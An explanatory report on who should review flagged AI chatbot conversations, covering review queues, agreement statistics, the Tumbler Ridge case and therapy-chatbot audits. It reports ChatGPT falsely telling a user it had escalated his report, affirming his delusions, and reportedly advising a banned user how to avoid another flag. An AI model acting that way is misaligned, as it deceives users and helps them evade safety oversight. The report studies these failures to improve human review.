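# Who should review flagged AI conversations: domain experts, trust-and-safety staff or crowdworkers

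## How a flagged conversation reaches a reviewer

Companies now offer AI systems as therapy companions, medical advisers and legal assistants, and people tell these systems things they might otherwise tell a professional. The company that offers the assistant (the deployer) often builds it on a language model that another company (the model provider) makes and runs. One or both of them store a transcript of each conversation. Nobody can read every transcript, so software scans them and marks, or flags, a small share for possible human attention. Users and staff can also flag conversations.

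A deployer can choose from roughly three kinds of reviewer for flagged transcripts. Domain experts, such as clinicians and lawyers, hold a qualification in the field the assistant serves. Trust-and-safety reviewers are generalists who apply a company's usage rules and act on accounts. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform, usually without any qualification in the field. Few studies have compared all three on the same transcripts from a deployed product, so most of the evidence on who reviews best comes from related work such as content moderation and hospital record review. The main sources on how transcripts reach reviewers are one large audit of real therapy conversations and companies' accounts of their own products, which describe how review is supposed to work.

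### From the message to the queue

In an invented case, a woman with bipolar disorder talks to a therapy assistant most evenings. One Thursday near midnight, she writes that she stopped her lithium on Sunday, that her head hasn't been this clear in years, and that she has finally worked out how to stop everyone worrying about her. The assistant congratulates her on the clarity and asks what she would like to do with it.

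A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, scores her message within seconds. Real products often use several such checks in sequence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks in Ash, a therapy assistant from the company Slingshot AI. A first model compares each user message with examples from real use and flags messages broadly. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the assistant's output more closely for up to five turns. All of this happens before a person reads the conversation.

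Suppose the checks on the lithium message come out uncertain and the software raises a flag. The transcript joins a queue with a label, perhaps a category and a severity score, which largely determines how soon anyone opens it. When Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* assessed Alongside, an app that reports to school counsellors, the testers found at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts labelled "Risk Level: None". A counsellor working down that dashboard might have skipped it. A queue also contains only what someone chose to search for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one time looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but nobody was yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

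The user usually can't tell whether any of this has happened, and the assistant can't reliably tell them. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes the transcripts of Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT and then asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter internally and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. But ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor see whether a flag exists, as Futurism reported from Adler's analysis.

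In the invented queue, a reviewer opens the transcript forty minutes after the message. She could close the flag, send the user a crisis message, lock the chat, suspend the account, phone someone, or report the AI's reply to the engineers as a fault. Her choice depends on what the deployer has asked her to decide.

### Four questions about one transcript

*Is the user at risk?* Stopping lithium abruptly raises the risk of relapse and suicide, and sudden clarity can be the start of a manic episode. The remark about everyone's worry could be a veiled reference to a suicide plan, or she may only mean to phone her sister more often. A clinician would want to know which, but a generalist checking a list of suicidal phrases would find none here. In a legal assistant, the answer might depend on an appeal deadline that falls tomorrow, and only someone who knows the deadline would see the danger.

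*Was the model's answer sound?* Here it wasn't. A competent reply would have asked about the medication and urged her to call the prescriber. Judging the answer also takes clinical knowledge, but it is separate from judging whether the user is in danger, because users can get good or bad answers whether or not they are in danger. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff in the trial of Therabot, a chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. Clinicians did that monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots in adolescent mental health conversations, separates the two judgments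 in its rating form. Clinicians first marked whether a criterion applied to the conversation, then rated whether the chatbot's response met, partly met or missed it.

The form's wording of this question affects the result. The psychologists who audited Ash sorted transcripts by whether the user showed risk and, if so, whether the assistant had given crisis resources. Three conversations about self-injury failed that test. In one, the assistant calmed the user without naming a hotline, and the user left feedback saying the urge to cut had gone. Stamatis and colleagues count this conversation as a failure, though they observe elsewhere that good clinical engagement is different from following a crisis script. A therapist using a less rigid form might have passed it.

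Deciding whether someone broke a usage rule takes close knowledge of the company's written policy and how colleagues have applied it before, so a psychiatrist has no advantage. The woman in the example broke no rule, though the assistant's reply may have broken the deployer's own rule about medication.

Whether someone must act now is partly a clinical question, since it depends on how soon harm might come. The rest is practical and depends on which country the user is in, whether the company holds a phone number, who has the authority to call it and what the law requires. A psychiatrist with the transcript but no contact details could recognise an emergency and be unable to act. Some companies therefore combine skills. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, for example, says that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases of possible violence.

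### The three kinds of reader

Domain experts have years of training, but little of it concerns chatbot transcripts. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation, with the judgment of six licensed clinicians from the mental health company Spring Health: two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists. The clinicians were trained and did practice ratings to align their standards. Three of them then independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Clinicians' time is expensive because deployers compete with clinical practice for it.

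What an expert may do with a finding depends on the job. The VERA-MH raters reviewed conversations with simulated users, so they had no one to help. At the other extreme, a client's own therapist can act on the finding directly. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* describes an assistant called coach that clients use between sessions. If the software detects a possible safety risk, it blocks the conversation and alerts the therapist, who assesses the client and decides whether to restore access. The therapist can also read the client's conversations with coach by default, unless the client has switched on a private mode. In the invented case, her therapist would already know about the lithium and what happened the last time she stopped taking it.

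Trust-and-safety reviewers are trained in the company's policy and tools, and they work on salary or through an outsourcing firm. Their strength is their authority over accounts. The small team described in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), for example, can ban users who plan to harm others. Where the company allows it, reviewers can also look beyond the flagged conversation to the rest of the account. This can matter a lot because some warning signs make sense only alongside an earlier, separate chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) discusses the same problem for the model itself. One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close it was. Later messages written only in the code did not trigger the safety classifier, but the conversational model, which had the explanation,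 responded with crisis resources. A human reviewer who saw only the later messages would not have understood them either.

Crowdworkers usually get a page of instructions, sometimes a qualifying test, and a fragment of text. They can't act on the account or contact the user, and the company typically combines several workers' answers into one label. They are paid the least of the three groups. The nearest published figure is for outsourced staff, who are not quite crowdworkers. Gizmodo, summarising a *Time* investigation, reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers, many earning under $2 an hour, had sifted through disturbing text to help build a filter for ChatGPT.

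Many real readers fall between these types. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. The contractors sometimes read whole conversations but do not see usernames. A contractor could mark the lithium reply as bad, which might improve a later model, but would not know who had sent the message.

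### Live review and later audit

In live review, the reviewer can still help the person in the transcript, as with OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature. If software detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may alert a contact they have nominated. Trained staff then read the conversation, with a target of under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The contact receives a short notification without the transcript. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that the feature is not an emergency service. An app called Sonar goes further by putting a trained person in every conversation with a student. Common Sense Media judged this the most protective design it assessed, but cautioned that coaches who approve AI-suggested replies all day may stop weighing them properly.

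An audit happens afterwards and can help only later users. The Ash study was an audit, and its reviewers read de-identified transcripts from people who had agreed to share data for research. The team drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, then ran an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label transcripts, four times on each conversation. Psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the live classifier had missed. For September, one positive run out of four was enough to flag a conversation. The judge flagged 576 conversations, of which the classifier had already caught 300. The psychologists read the other 276 and confirmed a risk in 45, but this was more reading than they could sustain. For December, the team required three positive runs, which left 68 conversations to read, and the psychologists confirmed a risk in 35.

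Auditors have time for a second opinion, and they can read conversations that nothing flagged. A live queue contains only flagged transcripts, so its staff never learn what the software let through. Live readers need the power to act and a backlog short enough that they can act in time. Many products split the work. Grow Therapy says that software does the blocking, the client's therapist handles the alert, and a team of licensed clinicians carries out routine reviews, with nobody monitoring chats in real time. Live review can also become an audit without anyone deciding that it should, as it would if the reader in the invented case opened the transcript the following Tuesday. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is meant to read.

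### How many flags are real

Three measures describe how well a tool or a person identifies real concerns. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real concerns that are flagged. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that are not flagged. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real concerns.

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations, of which 200 are real concerns, and the flagging tool has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. It also flags 2% of the 99,800 harmless conversations, which is 1,996. Of the 2,176 transcripts in the queue, only 180, or about 8%, are real concerns, so a reviewer reads about twelve transcripts for each one. This precision is low even though the tool is fairly accurate, because harmless conversations outnumber real concerns by about 500 to one and even a small error rate among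 them produces most of the flags.

In the Ash audit, clinicians who did not know the software's verdicts read 600 randomly drawn conversations and found a suicide or self-injury concern in six. At the December threshold, the judge had flagged all six, along with five of the 594 harmless conversations. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, its specificity 99.2% and its precision 55% (6 of 11). The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six cases, and Stamatis and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. Precision depends on how common concerns are, so the 55% would not carry over to a different product. Concerns made up 1% of the audit sample but make up 0.2% of the invented 100,000 conversations. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would flag all 200 real concerns there and about 840 harmless conversations, giving a precision of 19%.

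### Why raw agreement misleads

All of these measures assume that somebody knows which concerns are real. In practice, studies check a reader's judgments against another reader's opinion, so they also report how much readers agree. The simplest figure is the percentage of transcripts that two readers labeled the same way. When nearly all the transcripts are safe, that percentage is high almost regardless of how well the readers judge them.

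Imagine two readers who each label the same 100 transcripts:

| | Reader B: safe | Reader B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: safe** | 90 | 4 |
| **Reader A: unsafe** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92. Cohen's kappa asks how much of that goes beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.92. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each reader used each label just as often but assigned it at random. Each reader labels 94% of the transcripts "safe", so by chance both would label 0.94 × 0.94 of them "safe" and 0.06 × 0.06 "unsafe", which adds up to 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and those below 0.4 indicate poor agreement.

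Statisticians disagree about whether a low kappa like this reflects a problem with the readers or with kappa itself. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On one feature, the evaluators agreed 84% of the time but kappa was 0.04, largely because almost every trial fell into the same category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative when observed agreement is high. Zec and colleagues recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.88 for the same ratings.

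For the two readers in the table, AC1 would be about 0.91. That seems too high for this purpose, because readers are there to find unsafe transcripts, and these two agreed on only two of the ten that at least one of them called unsafe. Kappa at least reflects that disagreement, but it is hard to compare between studies, since the same two people would probably score higher on a queue with more real concerns in it. In the Ash audit, the psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 transcripts, or 97%. A little under a quarter of the transcripts they read were real concerns. If each psychologist confirmed about that share, kappa would be around 0.9, and the raw figure would overstate their agreement only slightly. When a study prints the whole table, anyone can check its agreement figures.

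High agreement does not establish accuracy, whichever statistic a study uses. Two generalists who both pass the lithium message agree completely.

Studies with more readers or finer scales tend to report one of two other measures. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of readers, even if some skipped transcripts, and on a severity scale it can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the transcripts rather than from differences between the readers or from noise.

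## What trust-and-safety teams catch and miss

A trust-and-safety reviewer who passes the lithium message may be doing her job correctly. She applies the company's written policy, and a policy that covers threats, suicide plans and weapons instructions gives her no reason to question a message from a woman who says her head is clear. Which risks she catches depends on what the policy writers anticipated, and she can act on them only in ways the company allows.

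### Policy-based review

Companies publish short usage rules and write a longer internal version with definitions and examples. To get consistent answers from many reviewers, they often turn this version into a decision tree. For example, a reviewer using a tree for violence might first check whether the user is writing fiction. If not, the reviewer looks for a wish to hurt someone, then for a target, a method and a date. The company might warn a user who expresses only a wish and ban one who also mentions a method. It would call the police only if the user expresses a wish and mentions a target, a method and a date.

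Managers check reviewers by slipping transcripts with known answers into the queue, or by having a senior colleague redo a sample of decisions. The people who run the policy supply the known answers, so a reviewer who matches 48 of 50 scores 96% on how well she follows the policy. If none of the 50 transcripts involves a stopped medication, she could score 100% and still let the lithium message through every time.

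A trust-and-safety reviewer also has the account history and enforcement powers that a visiting psychiatrist would lack. OpenAI says that it can extend a ban to the same person's other accounts, that it tries to stop them from opening new ones, and that users can appeal.

Trust-and-safety review suits explicit threats, because their meaning is clear and the main task is to respond quickly and consistently. It also suits repeat abuse, since a probing question that looks trivial alone seems more serious when the user has already had two warnings. Catching someone who returns after a ban mostly means matching devices, payment details and habits, which clinical training doesn't help with.

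Trust-and-safety teams are probably best suited to catching child sexual abuse material. The rule is explicit, and software can match known images by their digital fingerprints. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the US clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. The count shows that a company can report this material at scale, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports were correct.

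### OpenAI's routes for threats and for suicide risk

OpenAI sends conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others to a small team trained on its usage policies. In August 2025, OpenAI said that this team could refer a case to the police if it found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. The company was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

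By April 2026, the threat route had more stages. The first reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case up for a closer look. A small number of cases then get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. But if a generalist at the first stage mistakes a dangerous conversation for dark fiction and dismisses the flag, those experts won't see it.

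Conversations that suggest a possible suicide risk can go to a different group of reviewers, but only if the user has set up the Trusted Contact feature and the contact has accepted. These reviewers, whom OpenAI describes as "a small team of specially trained people", check every notification before it goes out and aim to do so in under an hour. According to OpenAI's help page, a conversation will not go to human review for this purpose unless the user sees a warning in the chat. Trained reviewers also help decide whether to notify the parents of teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

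OpenAI has published very little about who these reviewers are, describing them only as "trained" or "specially trained". Its descriptions don't cover clinical licences, hours of training, supervision, error rates or how often the team meets its one-hour target. The launch announcement mentions many clinicians, including a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, but they advised on the design of the feature. Nothing in the announcement supports the idea that a doctor checks each alert, though a reader could easily get that impression.

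### More than 200 police referrals

OpenAI made "over 200" police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day, according to its *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October 2026. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) pointed out that the post gives no countries, outcomes, figures for earlier quarters or count of the conversations behind the referrals. Outsiders need the outcomes to calculate the referrals' precision, and no one, including OpenAI, can calculate their sensitivity without some search for missed cases.

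The post offers two news stories as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil is accused of spending two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The police held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt. Rijo reports that the man's lawyer argues OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, neither investigators nor a specialist could have told from that record whether he had proposed a plan or gone along with one.

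OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months, but it has not committed to publishing error rates. Meanwhile, it is giving software more of the early decisions. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's post does not define the warning signs ChatGPT will look for.

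### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure of this kind of review began in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. These details come from a letter that OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

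On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It passed that account to the police. In the same letter, O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the first account under its revised criteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

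OpenAI admits all of that, but the lawsuits go further. Victims and families filed seven in April and thirty more in September, and British Columbia sued on 21 September. The province claims that one call to the RCMP, Canada's national police, could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It also alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The complaint bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). The families also allege that ChatGPT was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking.

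OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a lawyer's column in the Korean outlet iNews24, lists what remained unproven in late October: how specific the conversations were, who decided against a report, and whether a report would have stopped the attack. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the families' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

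Reading the conversations would settle some of this. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The company has since lost a bid to keep them secret, Global News reported in *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The only detailed public description so far comes from Mark Follman of *Mother Jones*, who says he read significant portions of the conversations from both accounts. He reported that the user told ChatGPT about the ban and that the chatbot suggested ways to avoid another flag. Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account but has had no answer, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

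### What went wrong in the review

Software found the first account and people read it, but detection failed on the second. That failure counts against using generalists, because catching banned users who come back is supposed to be one of their strengths. A reviewer who had seen the new conversations alongside the old ban would have had much stronger grounds for a referral.

The admitted facts point most clearly to the threshold. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, and the transcript has not changed, so the criteria must have. O'Leary says the revised criteria allow for a user who never discusses the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. This suggests that the earlier criteria gave those details a lot of weight, much like the invented decision tree above. But OpenAI made its statement after the outcome was known. A fairer test would have reviewers who don't know the outcome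 apply the new criteria to this account and a few hundred other banned ones, and count how many they would refer.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some safety staff wanted the company to tell the police. If that is right, they recognised the danger without a clinician's help, and a psychiatrist would have been one more person making a recommendation that the company rejected. Expertise may have been missing earlier, when the criteria were written. OpenAI brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine them only "several months" before the February 2026 letter.

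The lawsuits mainly allege a problem of authority, in which leaders overruled the safety team. If that happened, better reviewers would not have changed the outcome, and the remedy would be to let reviewers decide or to record who overruled them and why. This is still an allegation, and the threshold explanation does not depend on it.

A threat-assessment specialist, trained to judge whether a person is moving towards violence, would probably have read the first account differently, because such specialists don't wait for a stated plan. The US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks by 41 attackers in *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002). Fewer than one in five attackers had threatened their targets directly beforehand, but in about four-fifths of the attacks at least one other person knew that the attacker was thinking about or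 planning it. A reviewer who waits for an explicit threat would therefore miss most people like these. But the study looked only at attackers, so it doesn't show how many people talk the same way and never hurt anyone. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that number is likely to be very large.

The specialist might also have objected to a ban with no follow-up. A ban stops the company from helping the user, but the company also can no longer see what the user does next unless it catches the new account. She would also have wanted facts that no transcript contains, such as whether there were guns in the house and whether the police or a hospital already knew the person. OpenAI said in its motion to dismiss that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Canadian authorities could investigate these things and OpenAI could not, which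 is a reason to refer cases to them earlier, on weaker evidence, whatever the law on warning third parties requires. Earlier referral would also lead to more cases like the Brazilian farmer's, including some in which the user meant nothing by it.

### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks threatened nobody and broke no obvious rule during his delusional spiral in 2025, when ChatGPT told him that he had made world-changing discoveries and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later got the full record of more than a million words and ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on it. OpenAI had built these classifiers with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional wellbeing and released them publicly before the episode. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, they marked more than 85% for unwavering agreement with him and more than 90%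 for affirming that he was unique.

Adler produced these flags afterwards. They show that a tool for noticing the problem already existed, but they don't prove that reviewers saw warnings and ignored them, because there is no public evidence that OpenAI was running the tool on live conversations in May 2025. The flags also come from one extreme case. ChatGPT agreed with many people that spring, so without the same figures for ordinary conversations, it is hard to say how far Brooks's conversation would have stood out in a review queue.

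The human failure came later and is easier to establish. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to report serious psychological harm, offered the transcripts and warned that other users might be harmed more than he was. After an automated screening message, he got a personal reply about how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. He wrote back that his report was not about personality settings and asked for the trust-and-safety or legal team. The next reply said that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested marking bad answers with a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and got no better response. As far as Adler could tell, nobody with the power to change anything had read Brooks's reports.

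Support agents work in a similar way to trust-and-safety reviewers, matching each message to a category and sending the approved response. Brooks's complaint was about the model's behaviour and his own state of mind, but the nearest available category seems to have been product settings. An agent without psychiatric training could have recognised that something had gone badly wrong by reading his email carefully, but would also have needed somewhere to send it. Adler has some sympathy for the staff, who handle an enormous number of questions, often with no preparation for users in crisis.

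### Self-harm review at Facebook and in schools

Generalists have reviewed signs of suicide risk for longer on social media than in AI conversations, and Facebook's programme is the largest well-known example. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), by Facebook's Guy Rosen, described software that searched posts and live videos for suicidal language, including ones that no user had reported. The company's moderators, including a dedicated group trained in suicide and self-harm, reviewed flagged posts and could send the user support options or contact local emergency services. In one month, the software's detections led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which first responders visit someone who may be in danger. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg put the total at about 3,500 people, or roughly ten a day.

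These counts cover what reviewers did, but Facebook did not publish how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many posts its staff read to find them, or how many suicidal users they missed. Ian Barnett and John Torous criticised this secrecy in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019, arguing that a programme so close to medical care should be open to outside evaluation. The reviewers' decisions also shaped the software. Catherine Card, a product manager at Facebook, explained in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018) that keyword matching had failed because people joke about having so much homework that they want to kill themselves. Facebook therefore trained its classifier on reported posts, treating its reviewers' past decisions as the correct answers. If reviewers regularly missed a kind of warning sign, the software would have had more trouble finding it too.

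School monitoring has produced better figures on false alarms, because public schools must answer records requests. Gaggle, a US company, scans the files and messages in students' school accounts, and its staff check flagged items before alerting the school. Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press obtained data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested — for AI surveillance false alarms* (2025). Gaggle had sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 from homework.

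The precision was a little over one in three, even with people checking the flags. Many of the errors seem to come from missing context. In one incident, Gaggle's alerts about suspected nudity sent a group of photography students to the principal's office over harmless coursework that their own teacher could have recognised at once. But the Lawrence figures cover one district, and school officials decided which alerts were a "nonissue". A clinician might have reclassified some of them in either direction. One real alert in three may also be acceptable if the response is a private talk with a counsellor.

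The response is often more severe than that. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The count does not separate hospitalisations that may have saved a life from those that may have frightened a child for nothing. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke the software picked up in a chat with classmates, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

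Neither Facebook's figures nor the school data compare generalists with clinicians on the same messages. Both also come from posts and schoolwork written for friends or teachers. A chatbot transcript is usually longer and more candid, and half of it is the model's words, which Facebook's and Gaggle's reviewers never had to judge.

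## What clinicians find in therapy chatbot transcripts

An assistant's reply can be kind, obey every rule and still make the user's condition worse. In another invented case, a man who has panic attacks tells a therapy assistant he is dreading his sister's birthday dinner because the restaurant will be crowded and everyone will notice if he leaves. The assistant tells him he doesn't owe anyone his attendance and that looking after himself comes first. It offers to write an apology, which he sends. He feels better within a minute and thanks the assistant for understanding him.

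A trust-and-safety reviewer would find nothing to act on here, since neither side mentioned self-harm, the assistant gave no medical advice and the user left happy. A clinician would mark the reply as harmful, because avoiding a feared place brings quick relief that makes the next outing harder to face. Therapists usually treat panic by helping people approach what they fear in small steps, so a better reply might have helped him plan to stay for half an hour and sit near the door. Missing one dinner does little damage, but if the assistant also helps him avoid the supermarket, the office and his Tuesday football game, he could be almost housebound in two months while still giving every session five stars.

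Before their trial, Therabot's developers at Dartmouth College built a first chatbot that voiced despair and suicidal thoughts of its own, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). Any reader would have caught that. A later version always blamed users' problems on their parents. No usage rule forbids this, and someone who read only one such reply might mistake it for insight.

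Clinicians can also object to refusals that policy reviewers consider safe, since many policies treat a refusal as the safe answer once suicide comes up. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compares an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets difficult. Morrin bases the comparison on research into psychotherapy and crisis lines, where breaking off contact tends to lead to bad outcomes, but accepts that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

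Software seems to be worse at spotting harmful replies than at spotting users in danger. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, asked three clinicians to write 100 therapy conversations with a mix of subtle and obvious problems, then compared a monitoring tool, ASTRA, with human ratings. ASTRA caught all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm. It missed 6 of the 23 in which the assistant handled self-harm badly, and 8 of the 25 in which the assistant was rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate. The numbers are small and the transcripts were invented. None of the team's eight categories obviously fits the panic case, in which the assistant was considerate throughout.

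Other researchers have built tests for this kind of harmful agreement. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) pairs a simulated user's vulnerability, such as psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder, with something the user wants from the chatbot, such as help with avoidance or confirmation of a belief. Running each of the 30 pairings three times on each of nine chatbots produced 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The pairing matters because the same answer can help one person and harm another. "Trust your instincts" may reassure a nervous job applicant, but it could strengthen someone's belief that his neighbours are sending him signals.

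### Risk the user does not state

Clinicians learn to separate how much danger someone is in from how openly they talk about it. The clinicians who wrote the simulated users for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* gave each user one of four risk levels and, separately, one of three levels of disclosure, so a user can be in serious danger and only hint at it. Morrin describes a test in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks for a list of tall bridges. GPT-5 supplied the list, and someone who took the question literally would see nothing wrong with the reply.

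Some indirect signs of suicide risk mean little alone. Glasner, Michero and Stewart report in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) that Sona, a wellness chatbot, is instructed to ask directly about safety when several appear together. The signs include hopelessness, feeling like a burden, giving away possessions, withdrawing from other people and sudden calm after depression. The woman who stopped her lithium arguably shows two of these signs, in her new clarity and her wish to stop everyone worrying.

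Past suicidality needs similar care. A crude filter may treat "I tried to kill myself in 2019" as an emergency. A clinician would ask whether the person has suicidal thoughts now and whether there is a plan, but would still consider the history, because a past attempt raises the risk of another. Sona's counsellors used a short interview called the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), which counts a past attempt as a positive result even if the person has no current suicidal thoughts. A further question about suicidal thoughts at that moment identifies the acute cases. Of the seven people who screened positive in the first phase of the Sona study, two reported a past attempt but no current thoughts.

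The LLM judge in the Ash audit had narrower instructions. It was instructed not to flag suicidal thoughts that the user clearly placed in the past, unless there was evidence of current risk, and to treat an explicit denial of intent as strongly protective, unless the user was planning or preparing something or getting rapidly worse. Both rules make sense for software that screens thousands of conversations, since false alarms distress users and waste clinicians' time. But if a user denies intent convincingly, a psychologist will probably never see the conversation, and Morrin warns that the highest-risk patients sometimes say the least.

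### Harm that builds over weeks

The man with panic attacks gets worse over two months, though no single conversation looks alarming. Morrin argues that this pattern is common in the serious cases now reaching clinics and newspapers. A minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Along the way, they may sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively and withdraw from other people, even if the chatbot never produces an overtly unsafe message. Morrin compares judging only the final output to limiting an alcohol programme to people with visible jaundice.

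Most safety tests are too short to capture this. Multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. One longer test, Psychosis-bench, uses 12-turn scenarios and scores whether the model challenges, goes along with or amplifies a delusion as the conversation develops. A clinician could review a long transcript by hand in much the same way, noting where the assistant first agreed with a doubtful belief, whether it ever disagreed afterwards and how certain the user became. In the panic case, she would find the first excuse the assistant wrote and list the places the man has since stopped going.

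She can do this only with several weeks of conversations in front of her, and current flagging tools are not designed to send her those. The Ash judge had access to summaries of a user's earlier sessions, but its instructions listed "cumulative risk" without clear signs in the current session as a bad reason to flag. Sona's classifier received up to five summaries of earlier conversations and also couldn't raise an alert without evidence in the current one. Without this restriction, a person who mentioned suicide once might trigger a flag every evening. But the restriction also means that a slow decline may never produce a session bad enough to flag. To find this kind of harm, a deployer would probably have to sample users at random instead of conversations, and pay clinicians to read a month or two of each person's record.

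Nobody yet knows how many users clinicians would find by reading transcripts this way. Morrin's paper argues largely from individual cases, and it calls for clinicians to collect suspected cases, along with transcripts that patients agree to donate and links to their health records.

### The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations

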